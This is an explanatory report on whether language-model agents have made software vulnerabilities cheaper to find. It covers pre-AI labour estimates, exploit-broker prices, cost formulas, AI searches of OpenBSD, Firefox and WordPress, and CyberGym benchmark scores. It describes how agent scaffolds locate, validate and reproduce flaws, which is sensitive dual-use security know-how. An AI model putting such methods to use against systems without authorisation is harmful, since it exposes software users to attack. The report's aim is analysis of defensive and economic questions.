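# Does AI make software vulnerabilities cheaper to find? The evidence since 2024

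## What is a software vulnerability, and what did finding one cost before AI?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Software makers and academic researchers look for these flaws to fix them, while criminals, spies and the firms that supply them look for flaws to use. Finding each flaw has traditionally taken specialists weeks of work. Since 2024, systems built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have found first a few and later thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, and some developers say that the cost of finding one has collapsed. Whether they are right depends on what "finding one" includes and what it cost before.

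### One flaw, from bug to attack

A bug is any mistake in a program, whether or not it matters for security. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and only some of those are useful to an attacker in practice, since the faulty code may be where no outside input can reach it.

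One flaw that became known in September 2023 went through every later stage. It was in a library (shared code that many programs include) for reading WebP images. Cloudflare's *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability* (2023) notes that virtually every application that handles these images uses this library. The flaw was a buffer overflow, which means the program could write data past the end of the memory it had reserved.

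A suspected flaw like this, whether a person or a tool found it, is only a candidate report until someone confirms it. The usual way to do that is with a proof of concept, an input or small program that shows the flaw is real, for example by making the software crash. Producing one for Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, a technical blog post from the weeks after the fix, took about three full working days, even though the author had a good deal of help from another researcher and both already knew which lines of code had changed. A report becomes an accepted vulnerability once the software's maintainers confirm that it describes a real security flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, insist on distinguishing candidate reports from accepted vulnerabilities because public debate tends to call both "bugs" and count them together.

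An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. On a modern phone, one vulnerability is seldom enough, because several layers of defence separate, say, an incoming message from the rest of the device. Attackers therefore combine several vulnerabilities into an exploit chain. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, this is why Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys exploits, asks for chains.

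Citizen Lab, a Canadian spyware research group, caught such a chain while checking the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. According to Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023), the chain could compromise iPhones running the latest version of iOS without any action by the owner, and attackers were using it to install Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. They were exploiting the flaws "in the wild", meaning against a real target without permission. The flaws were also zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the maker has no fix for yet, usually because it does not know of them.

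Apple released its fix on September 7, 2023. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, recounts that the update listed two flaws, one of them in Apple's image-handling code, and that Citizen Lab linked both to the captured chain. Each received a CVE entry, a numbered record in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign these numbers and publish the records. Apple had reported the WebP flaw to Google a day before its own update, and Google fixed its Chrome browser within five days under a separate CVE number. Isosceles thinks the WebP flaw and Apple's image flaw were probably the same. If so, one bug produced two catalogue entries, and counting CVE numbers would overstate the number of discoveries. After the library was fixed, every other program that contained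 the old code still had to adopt the new version.

Attackers have used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities in real attacks, according to guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA on *BOD 22-01*, its directive telling US federal agencies which flaws to fix first. Of those, 42% were used on the day they were disclosed, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. CISA keeps a list of these known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), and the security firm VulnCheck keeps another. The figures use data going back to 2019, so they are a fair baseline for the period before AI, although they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

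### How people searched before language models

The oldest method is for an expert to read the code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that such a review takes days, weeks or sometimes months, largely because the reader examines the program in depth, which is also the method's strength. The Isosceles post suggests that somebody probably found the WebP flaw this way, by patiently checking whether the code's assumptions about size always held, and that most reviewers would probably have given up. The method is limited by the number of expert readers. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs web servers, phones and cloud services, has more than 30 million lines, and that few specialists review it for timing faults.

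Fuzzing looks for flaws by running a program rather than reading its code. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The usual kind keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. Most of the labour goes into setting up the fuzzer for a particular program. One of RAND's interviewees said that it may then find a flaw within seconds, but that the flaws it finds are mostly shallow. Ablon and Bogart also cite an experiment in which researchers planted vulnerabilities in a product and fuzzers found less than 2% of them.

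Fuzzing missed a flaw in the WebP library, even though a Google project had fuzzed the library for years, including the component that held the flaw. The flaw appeared only when a long series of unlikely conditions held together. An input that missed by a single bit produced an ordinary error message, which gave the fuzzer no sign that it was close. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer for that part of the code. Isosceles reports running it for a while without finding the flaw.

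Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool may trace data from an outside source through the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation, or it may search for patterns that experts already know to be dangerous. Static analysis can cover paths that no test exercises. However, Bajaj and colleagues describe it as over-approximating, which means it allows for behaviour that the real program never shows. This produces false alarms, which a person has to separate from the real warnings. Tools that match patterns also miss mistakes that fit none of them. Another technique, symbolic execution, works out mathematically which inputs would lead down a given path. It is precise, but too slow for large programs.

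By the 2010s, automation had already made some kinds of bug much cheaper to find. Pesoli and colleagues argue that high-end work remained expensive, because it takes much more effort to turn an input that crashes a program into an exploit that works reliably against a well-defended device.

### What a language-model agent adds

Researchers had applied machine learning to finding vulnerabilities for nearly a decade, mostly by training models to predict whether a piece of code was vulnerable. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that runs tools in a loop towards a goal, using surrounding software called a scaffold. In the workflow that Bajaj and colleagues set out, the agent first maps the program and its entry points, then chooses which components and types of flaw to investigate. It reads that code and forms a specific guess about what could go wrong. It then tests the guess by running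 an input or a script against the program, or by having a second agent check it. If the guess fails, the agent gathers more evidence or discards it. The testing step matters most for cost because it removes many of the false reports that a person would otherwise have to examine.

In one of their cases, an agent used this loop to find a race condition in the Linux kernel, a fault that appears only when two activities overlap in a particular order. The fault had survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite constant fuzzing and several rounds of human review. The two activities were in distant parts of the code, and a fuzzer got no feedback that it was getting closer until they collided. The agent identified the related functions in both parts and directed an existing fuzzer at them. After a crash, it read the crash report, proposed a cause and wrote a proof of concept, failing many times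 before it succeeded some hours later. The agent did the reading that an expert would otherwise have done, but still used the fuzzer to trigger the crash. The researchers chose these cases from their own work, so the cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it succeeds.

### What a vulnerability cost, and what it sold for

The best evidence on labour before AI comes from the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart obtained records from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits. The records came from a private group of exploit developers, which they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Once a vulnerability had been discovered, developing a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days; 71% of the exploits were ready within a month, and the slowest took 955 days. The records did not include the time spent searching for vulnerabilities, so the study relied on interviews with six teams and individuals,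 who estimated that searching took between two weeks and three months, with an average of about a month.

They used these figures to estimate the cost of labour. A developer on $150,000 a year, with 40% added for the employer's overheads and 261 working days in the year, costs about $805 a day. A month of searching is 21.45 working days and 22 days of exploit development is 15.73 working days, for a total of roughly $29,900. By the same arithmetic, the search alone costs about $17,000, a little over half. The total excludes equipment and, more importantly, every search that found nothing. Researchers often gave up on a product after a few months at most, and one group had been looking at a single product for 18 months. The true average cost per success must have been higher, but the study doesn't provide a way to estimate by how much.

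The owner of a zero-day exploit could expect to keep it for some time. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before outsiders discovered and published the underlying vulnerability, and in a typical year outsiders found only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile. Ablon and Bogart could not tell whether this was because vulnerabilities are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one or because each one is so hard to find.

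The price of a flaw or exploit depended on the buyer. Many software makers run bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mainly to governments. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports what one broker, Crowdfense, offered in 2024.

| Buyer and date | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
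| Bounty platforms, about 2016 (Ablon and Bogart) | $300–$650 on average | A report that lets the maker fix the flaw |
| Apple's bounty, 2026 (Bajaj and colleagues) | Up to $2 million | A remote attack on its devices that needs no action by the user |
| Government market, about 2017 (Ablon and Bogart) | Mostly $50,000–$100,000 | A working exploit |
| Crowdfense, 2024 (SecurityWeek) | $2–3 million | A working Chrome exploit that also gains higher privileges |
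| Crowdfense, 2024 (SecurityWeek) | $2.5–3.5 million | The same for Apple's browser, Safari |
| Crowdfense, 2024 (SecurityWeek) | Up to $5 million (Android) or $7 million (iPhone) | A full chain that needs no action by the user |
| Crowdfense, 2024 (SecurityWeek) | Up to $9 million | A full chain that arrives by text message |

The amounts differ by a factor of more than ten thousand because a broker pays for reliable access that nobody else has, while a bounty pays for information that will soon be worthless to an attacker, since the software's maker uses it to fix the flaw. Crowdfense considered only fully functional exploits, and priced partial chains in proportion.

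Published offers are also a poor guide to actual sales. Sellers told Ablon and Bogart that people in the trade commonly exaggerated prices to anyone who might print them, while one firm said it charged three to five times the figures on a competitor's public list. Even so, offers have clearly risen. Crowdfense's highest offer in 2019 was $3 million. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attribute such increases to better defences, which made exploitation slower and more complex.

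Compared with $30,000 of labour, these prices suggest that buyers were paying mainly for scarcity, as RAND concluded in 2017. The cost of searching could therefore fall steeply without an equal fall in the price of a finished chain. Bounties are more directly tied to the search itself, and spending on them has been rising. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, though by then AI was already being used to find vulnerabilities.

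### Events from 2024 to late 2026

Bajaj and colleagues describe the contest in this list, and Pesoli and colleagues the events of early and spring 2026.

- 2024: teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest of the US defence research agency DARPA, still relied more on older tools than on AI.
- November 2024: Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in a widely used database program.
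- August 2025: the finalists' systems in DARPA's contest found 18 zero-days in open-source software that was in real use.
- Early 2026: the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.
- Spring 2026: Anthropic reported thousands of candidate vulnerabilities from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.
- April 2026: Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in the browser, counting all sources.
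- October 2026: Bajaj and colleagues reported about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, which they had found with the help of generally available models.

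## How should the cost of finding a bug be counted?

People who publish a cost per bug differ in which expenses they include and which bugs they count. Some include only the fee for using the model, while others add the hours people spend checking its output. Some divide the total by the number of bugs the model reports, others by the number that maintainers confirm. Depending on these choices, the cost per bug for one search of a single operating system in 2026 ranges from under $50 to almost $20,000.

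### Five stages of work

Pesoli and colleagues divide the work into five stages, each with its own cost, from the first run of an agent to the release of a fix.

| Stage | Symbol | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidate reports | C_G | q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools |
| Validation: reproducing each report and removing duplicates | C_V | N_c × h_v × w_v |
| Proof of impact, where maintainers need it to set priorities | C_I | N_s × h_i × w_i |
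| Preparing the fix: a patch, tests and an explanation for reviewers | C_R | N_s × h_r × w_r |
| Triage | C_T | N_s × h_t × w_t |

Triage normally means sorting incoming reports by whether they are real, new and urgent. Here it also includes disclosing the flaw, reviewing the fix and shipping it.

The first row is mostly the cost of computing. The number of runs, q, includes runs that find nothing. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) that the model reads and writes in one run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. C_tools is the cost of everything else the machines do, such as building and running the software being tested.

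The other four rows cover labour costs. N_c is the number of candidate reports, and N_s is the number that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. Each h is the number of hours one report takes at that stage, and each w is the hourly cost of the person doing the work, including overheads.

Anthropic's list prices show how the first row works. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. A run that read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 would therefore cost $15 with Opus and $3 with Haiku, before adding C_tools. Haiku might not make the whole search cheaper, though, because if it produced more false reports, people would spend longer checking them.

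The cost per validated finding is

C_finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s)

where π_s is the share of candidate reports that prove to be genuine vulnerabilities, so that N_c × π_s is the same as N_s. The cost per accepted fix also includes the last two stages:

C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

Someone who cares only about flaws that an attacker could exploit needs a third version. It adds C_I to the costs in the first formula and multiplies the number of findings by π_e, the share of genuine vulnerabilities that are exploitable.

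Substituting the labour estimate for C_V into the first formula shows that validation adds h_v × w_v / π_s to the cost of each finding, however many reports there are. If checking a report takes an hour at $150 and one report in five is genuine, each finding costs $750 to check, even if the model is free. If half the reports were genuine, it would cost $300. Once model use is cheap, better filtering can therefore save more than further cuts in token prices.

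The formula for accepted fixes divides by confirmed vulnerabilities, so it gives the true cost of a fix only if maintainers fix all of them. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), an article about what software makers do with flaws they already know of, provides the missing number, which is the fraction of identified vulnerabilities that are fixed. Sistany counts a flaw as identified only after someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates, since otherwise an organisation running five overlapping scanners would look worse than one running a single scanner well.

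Little is known about how much the last two stages cost. Sistany argues that the expensive parts of fixing a flaw are usually checking what else the change affects, applying it to older versions, scheduling a release and getting customers to upgrade, but knows of no published cost breakdown that would confirm this.

### The OpenBSD search

The range from $50 to $20,000 comes from a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic ran such searches. The researchers had the model rank a project's files by how likely each was to contain interesting bugs. They then started agents on the most promising files, each in an isolated environment where it could read the code and run the software. Another agent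 filtered out bug reports that were wrong or unimportant.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a flaw that would let an outsider crash machines remotely, the most serious of the search, and "several dozen more findings". Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, and divide:

$20,000 / 48 = $417 and $20,000 / 24 = $833

Both results are upper limits, because the total was under $20,000. They are also costs per reported finding, so each real vulnerability cost more if some findings were duplicates or had no bearing on security. Pesoli and colleagues could not work out how much more, because Anthropic had not published the share of findings that proved genuine or the hours people spent validating them.

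The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. People often quote this figure, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. A searcher has to be prepared to pay the campaign cost, which covers all the runs, including those that found nothing.

The $20,000 paid for the whole campaign, which found several dozen other flaws as well as this one. The common shorthand "$20,000 bug" is therefore accurate only for a buyer who has no use for the others.

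Comparing the cost with that of human labour has the same problem. Ablon and Bogart's figures imply about $17,000 of expert time per search, but this leaves out failed searches and applies to flaws that were good enough for developers to build exploits on. The OpenBSD total includes failed runs but not people's time, and its findings were of mixed quality. If two of them were good enough for an exploit developer, the model cost was up to $10,000 each, which is not much of a saving. If twenty were, it was up to $1,000 each, about a seventeenth of the human figure. Whether the cost has collapsed, as some developers say, therefore depends heavily on π_e, which nobody has published for this search.

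### The Firefox search

For Firefox, Anthropic published more about the results and less about the cost. It reports that over two weeks in early 2026 it used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Somebody therefore had to examine about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one.

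Anthropic at first validated the model's findings itself. The model produced its first report of a flaw after twenty minutes, and three of the company's researchers checked it in turn before filing it. By the time they had finished, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each report first. This moved much of the validation from Anthropic to Mozilla, which would have lowered Anthropic's cost per finding without reducing the total work.

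Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. The $4,000 that it did disclose was for a separate experiment in writing exploits. Pesoli and colleagues therefore work with assumed figures. If the runs cost between $5,000 and $20,000, that would be $227 to $909 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. For validation they assume between half an hour and two hours per report, by someone who costs $100 to $250 an hour:

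112 × (0.5 to 2 hours) × ($100 to $250) = $5,600 to $56,000

Checking adds $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability, for a total of roughly $480 to $3,450. These amounts are illustrative. Checking could plausibly cost as much as the model or several times more, but nobody measured either cost.

Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security found more than 300 serious flaws in 72 hours of scanning WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for a popular website-building system. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, they spent an average of about $20 on tokens per flaw and then took 30 to 60 minutes to verify each one by hand. That checking time is in the lower part of the assumed range. At $100 to $250 an hour, checking would cost $50 to $250 per flaw, or 2.5 to 12.5 times as much as the tokens. Checking 300 flaws would take 150 to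 300 hours of human work. Steven Yu of TrendAI warns that the $20 figure depends heavily on the code, and many WordPress plugins are written by volunteers with no security budget.

### Were the other 90 Firefox reports wrong?

The reports outside the 19.6% success rate were also real bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes them as "90 other bugs, most of which are now fixed". Some were assertion failures, where a built-in check fails and stops the program. Fuzzers traditionally find these too. Others were logic errors of types that fuzzers had not found. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) likewise reports that these were real faults without security consequences, some of which affected users' experience.

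Carlini and colleagues go further and state that all 112 reports were true positives. They attribute this to AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program misuses memory. An agent that has to trigger the tool cannot easily report an imaginary flaw. The two accounts are consistent because every report described a real bug, and about a fifth of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

Charging the whole validation estimate to the 22 vulnerabilities treats the time spent checking the other 90 bugs as waste, although Mozilla went on to fix most of them. Spread over all 112 bugs, the assumed cost is $50 to $500 each. The reports came with small test cases that let Mozilla's engineers reproduce each fault quickly, so confirming that a bug was real may have cost less than the top of the assumed range. Deciding whether it mattered for security could still have taken longer.

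The count of 14 high-severity flaws also doesn't show how many are exploitable. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla's engineers assign this rating based on predictable symptoms, such as certain memory errors, and generally don't build exploits to check. They assume that any such flaw could be exploitable with enough effort, and prefer to spend their time finding and fixing more flaws. Mozilla therefore largely skips the proof-of-impact step in the cost model. This is sensible for a defender who intends to fix the flaw anyway, but it means the cost per high-severity Firefox bug can't be used as an estimate of an attacker's cost per usable bug.

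The confirmed share may be defined differently in another campaign. On its dashboard of reported flaws, Anthropic defines a "true positive rate" as the share of findings reviewed by people that were confirmed as valid. Those confirmed findings include real bugs that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers chose not to fix, neither of which would count as a new, accepted vulnerability.

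Its results from a scan of 281 open-source projects also show why such a rate can't be assumed to hold for a whole search. By late May 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they had reviewed, or 90.8%. But Anthropic had 23,019 candidates in all, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* relays a warning that the reviewed ones were probably not a random selection. π_s for the whole set could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the unreviewed candidates were real, to 99%, if all of them were. The cost per real finding could therefore vary by a factor of thirteen for the same spending on model use.

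The same scan illustrates the gap in the formula for accepted fixes. Maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 reports by then, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code, so the campaign's cost per fix was about fifteen times its cost per acknowledged report. Many fixes were presumably still in progress, so this ratio should fall over time, and any cost per fix needs a date.

### What do rising prices say about cost?

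The cost of finding a flaw is different from the price someone will pay for it. Pesoli and colleagues list five influences on price: how useful the flaw is to the buyer, how scarce it is, how exclusive and operationally demanding the product has to be, the legal and disclosure risks, and what substitutes are available. They write price as a function of these influences but don't specify its form, so it can serve as a checklist but can't be used to calculate prices. Production cost affects price indirectly, by limiting supply.

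A bug can cost far less to find than it would sell for. In July 2026, Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way for an outsider to run code on WordPress sites without logging in. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), this took about ten hours and $25 of computing, and exploit brokers would pay orders of magnitude more for the exploit. The $25 excludes Kues's work in choosing the target, directing the model and validating the result. It is also the cost of a success that the firm chose to publicise, so it has the same hindsight problem as the $50 run.

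Some people in the industry see high prices for vulnerabilities as evidence that finding them has not become cheap in general. Vlcek notes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the highest broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and are now $7–9 million, even though fuzzing and other automated methods improved over the same period. Vlcek argues that if discovery were becoming a commodity, the extra supply would have pushed these offers down. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI tools that find vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe that discovery is still difficult and valuable.

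The figures don't support so broad a conclusion. Crowdfense was already offering up to $9 million in 2024, when AI systems were finding only occasional flaws in real software, so the figures are weak evidence about AI. Testing the effect of the 2026 searches would require later prices for the same product. The offers are also for finished exploit chains, which better defences have made harder to build, so the offers can rise even while finding bugs gets cheaper.

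Vlcek makes a better argument about exclusivity. If everyone puts the same question to the same few public models, everyone finds the same flaws, and those flaws have almost no resale value. Flaws that only one party can find become more valuable by comparison. If this is right, though, prices for rare flaws can stay high even if the cost of finding common ones falls steeply. Vlcek accepts that finding shallow flaws, especially in code that has never had serious scrutiny, has become easy to automate and has lost most of its value.

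A lower cost may matter most for that kind of code. Sistany takes up computer scientist Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was never well protected. The few experts worked where the market for zero-days made it worthwhile, so other software was safe mainly because it wasn't worth their time. On this view, cheaper searching makes many more programs worth attacking, even if the price of an iPhone exploit chain stays the same.

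### What would make two campaigns comparable?

At least two AI searches of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, have a published cost. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs and found "several" important vulnerabilities besides the one they describe in detail. The startup depthfirst reported 21 flaws for about $1,000 of computing, or about $48 per flaw, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000*. Its total was about a tenth of Anthropic's, but a fair comparison would also need a full count of the flaws Anthropic found, the severity of the flaws in both searches, and the cost of any earlier attempts that led up to the $1,000 run.

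Pesoli and colleagues propose sixteen items that every campaign should report. The table compares these items with what Anthropic and Mozilla disclosed about the OpenBSD and Firefox searches.

| What to report | OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Firefox, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Candidates after removing duplicates | "Several dozen" findings | 112 |
| Reports submitted to maintainers | Unpublished | 112 |
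| Accepted vulnerabilities | Unpublished | 22 |
| Reports reviewed per accepted vulnerability | Unknown | 5.1 |
| Severity | Described for the worst flaw | 14 high |
| Whether the flaws are exploitable | Remote crash shown for one | Tested only with some defences removed |
| Supporting evidence | Detailed account of one flaw | Test cases and proofs of concept |
| Hours of validation | Unpublished | Unpublished |
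| Hours spent assessing impact | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Hours of review by maintainers | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| State of patches and tests | Worst flaw fixed | All 22 fixed, and most of the other 90 |
| Time to the first useful finding | Unpublished | 20 minutes |
| Number of runs and cost of failed ones | 1,000 runs, failures included in the total | Unpublished |
| Effort spent on the scaffold | Design described, effort unpublished | Unpublished |
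| Computing and model costs | Under $20,000 | Unpublished |

The cost per accepted vulnerability cannot be calculated for either search, or compared between them, because the OpenBSD search has no count of accepted vulnerabilities to divide its total cost by, and the Firefox search has a count but no cost. Both also lack data on human time, which has the widest of the assumed ranges. A few timesheets would be enough to replace that range.

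Anyone reporting a campaign's cost per vulnerability also has to explain what they count as one vulnerability. Mozilla gave each of the 22 Firefox flaws its own CVE number, but it groups bugs that its own staff find. Three CVE entries for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Dividing the cost of that work by the number of CVEs would give a figure about a hundred times higher than dividing it by the number of bugs.

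### Costs that the published figures leave out

Even if every published campaign disclosed everything, unpublished projects would still be missing from the evidence. Pesoli and colleagues point out that most of the public evidence comes from well-funded organisations with good reason to announce successes, while abandoned searches and tools that produced mostly false reports tend to stay private. Suppose three teams each spend $20,000, and one finds nothing and doesn't publish. An average of the two published results would understate the cost per finding by a third. RAND's estimate of human labour had the same flaw, so the AI and human cost estimates are both too low by unknown amounts.

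Building the scaffold costs money too. The WordPress researchers built theirs in three days. RAND estimated that a developer cost $805 a day, so that is about $2,400 for each person involved, or $8 per flaw across 300 flaws, which hardly changes the total. Mozilla's engineers, however, write that their system for Firefox took "significant iteration" in close contact with the people fixing the bugs, and that much of it is specific to Firefox and would not transfer to another project. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, most visibly the fixes. Mozilla has put no price on any of this work, or on its earlier response to Anthropic's 112 reports, for which it called in several engineering teams. Brian Grinstead, one of its senior engineers, told Axios that the response was like an incident response.

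The price of model access is also uncertain. Anthropic searched OpenBSD with its own model, which it had decided not to make generally available. Sistany therefore treats results from such restricted models as evidence that the capability exists, not of what it would cost an ordinary customer. Kues estimated $25 for the WordPress search because it used about half of a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. That flat fee may not reflect the list price of the same number of tokens or OpenAI's cost of supplying them.

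## What do benchmarks of bug finding measure, and what do the scores show?

The searches of OpenBSD, Firefox and WordPress are hard to compare because they covered different code and counted different things. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every AI system the same tasks and scoring the results by the same rule. But the tasks need known answers, whereas in a real search nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

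The early benchmarks were small. Cybench, from 2024, has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden piece of text. Several studies that year tested agents on one-day vulnerabilities, flaws that already have a public description and a fix but that attackers can still exploit on machines without the fix.

Both kinds of test have become too easy for newer models. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges and the model solved them all. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative. CVE-Bench, which builds on the one-day work, tests agents on 40 critical flaws in web software, both with and without prior information. Doroshenko lists a CVE-Bench score of 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

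### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, and developers including Anthropic have used it in their reports on new models. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, which stores the input that triggered each crash and checks whether developers have fixed the cause. For each vulnerability, the researchers prepared one copy of the program from just before the fix and one from just after. They then had a language model rewrite the developers' note about the fix as a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long.

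In the standard task, the agent receives this description, the source code from before the fix and a working copy of the program. The codebases have a median of about 1,100 files and 390,000 lines. The agent has to produce a proof of concept. It can submit an input, see how the program responds and try again.

To score the task, the benchmark runs the agent's input on both copies of the program with a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer, which turns memory errors into crashes. The input succeeds if the old copy crashes and the fixed copy doesn't. If both crash, the agent gets no credit. It has probably hit a different flaw, or the fix was incomplete. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent succeeds.

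The standard task is Level 1 of four difficulty levels.

| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code from before the fix | An open search for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The same code and a description of the flaw | A public report without a proof of concept |
| 2 | All of this, and a record of where the program crashed | A more complete report |
| 3 | All of this, the fix and the fixed code | An attack on machines that lack an available update |

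The official leaderboard of Wang and colleagues ranks only Level 1 results, so the well-known scores come from agents that were given a description of roughly what was wrong. In Pesoli and colleagues' five-stage cost model, this task is closer to validating a report than to generating one. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it.

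Wang and colleagues chose the task because public reports often lack a working proof of concept. They cite earlier research in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from such a report. Ablon and Bogart estimated labour costs at $805 a day, which puts five hours of an eight-hour day at about $500. Running an agent on the whole benchmark in 2025 cost about $3,000, or $2 per task. At 17.9%, the best success rate on the full set at the time, that is about $11 per reproduced flaw, including the cost of failed attempts.

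These two amounts cover work of different difficulty. The agents did best on flaws that a very short input could trigger. When the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was in about two thirds of the tasks, they succeeded about 10% of the time. An expert who had to reproduce every report would still have done most of the work in 2025, including nearly all the hard cases.

### From 17.9% to over 90%

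The 17.9% came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 22.0% when Wang and colleagues let it reason at length, up from 7.7% with minimal reasoning. The margin of error for a sample that size is nearly five percentage points either way, so 22.0% was not a clear lead over Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the later scores come from the developers themselves. *CyberGym*, a summary with the same title as the benchmark's paper, gives Anthropic's April 2026 results on the full set, with one attempt per task. OpenAI released a specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alongside the tools it announced in *Daybreak* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the model's score, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares it with Anthropic's next model. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim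 in Tech Times* reports the highest score, which Microsoft's MDASH system achieved in June 2026.

| Reported | Model or system | Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, full set | 17.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, 300 tasks | 22.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, full set | 51% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, full set | 67% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, full set | 83.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
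| May 2026 | MDASH, a system of over 100 agents | 88.45% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| June 2026 | MDASH | 96.55% |

The MDASH scores measure a combination of agents and models, unlike the other scores. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, running on several models, to propose flaws, debate them and try to prove them. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* compares the system's first score directly with those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are single models. A combination has an advantage because different agents solve different tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, the scaffolds had similar success rates, but 18.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them, nearly twice the best individual result.

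The score doesn't include the cost of that advantage. Four agents use roughly four times as much computing as one. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* also says human security experts created and tuned the agents, and their time is part of the cost of building the scaffold.

For single models, the rise from 17.9% to 83.1% in less than a year is too large for scaffolds or random variation to explain. Differences among the top scores mean much less. Depthfirst, a security company that sells its own tools for finding flaws, argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that Level 1 has served its purpose. Several companies report scores above 90%, and some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself, for instance when the description, the fix and the recorded crash don't agree. The difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark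 rather than skill.

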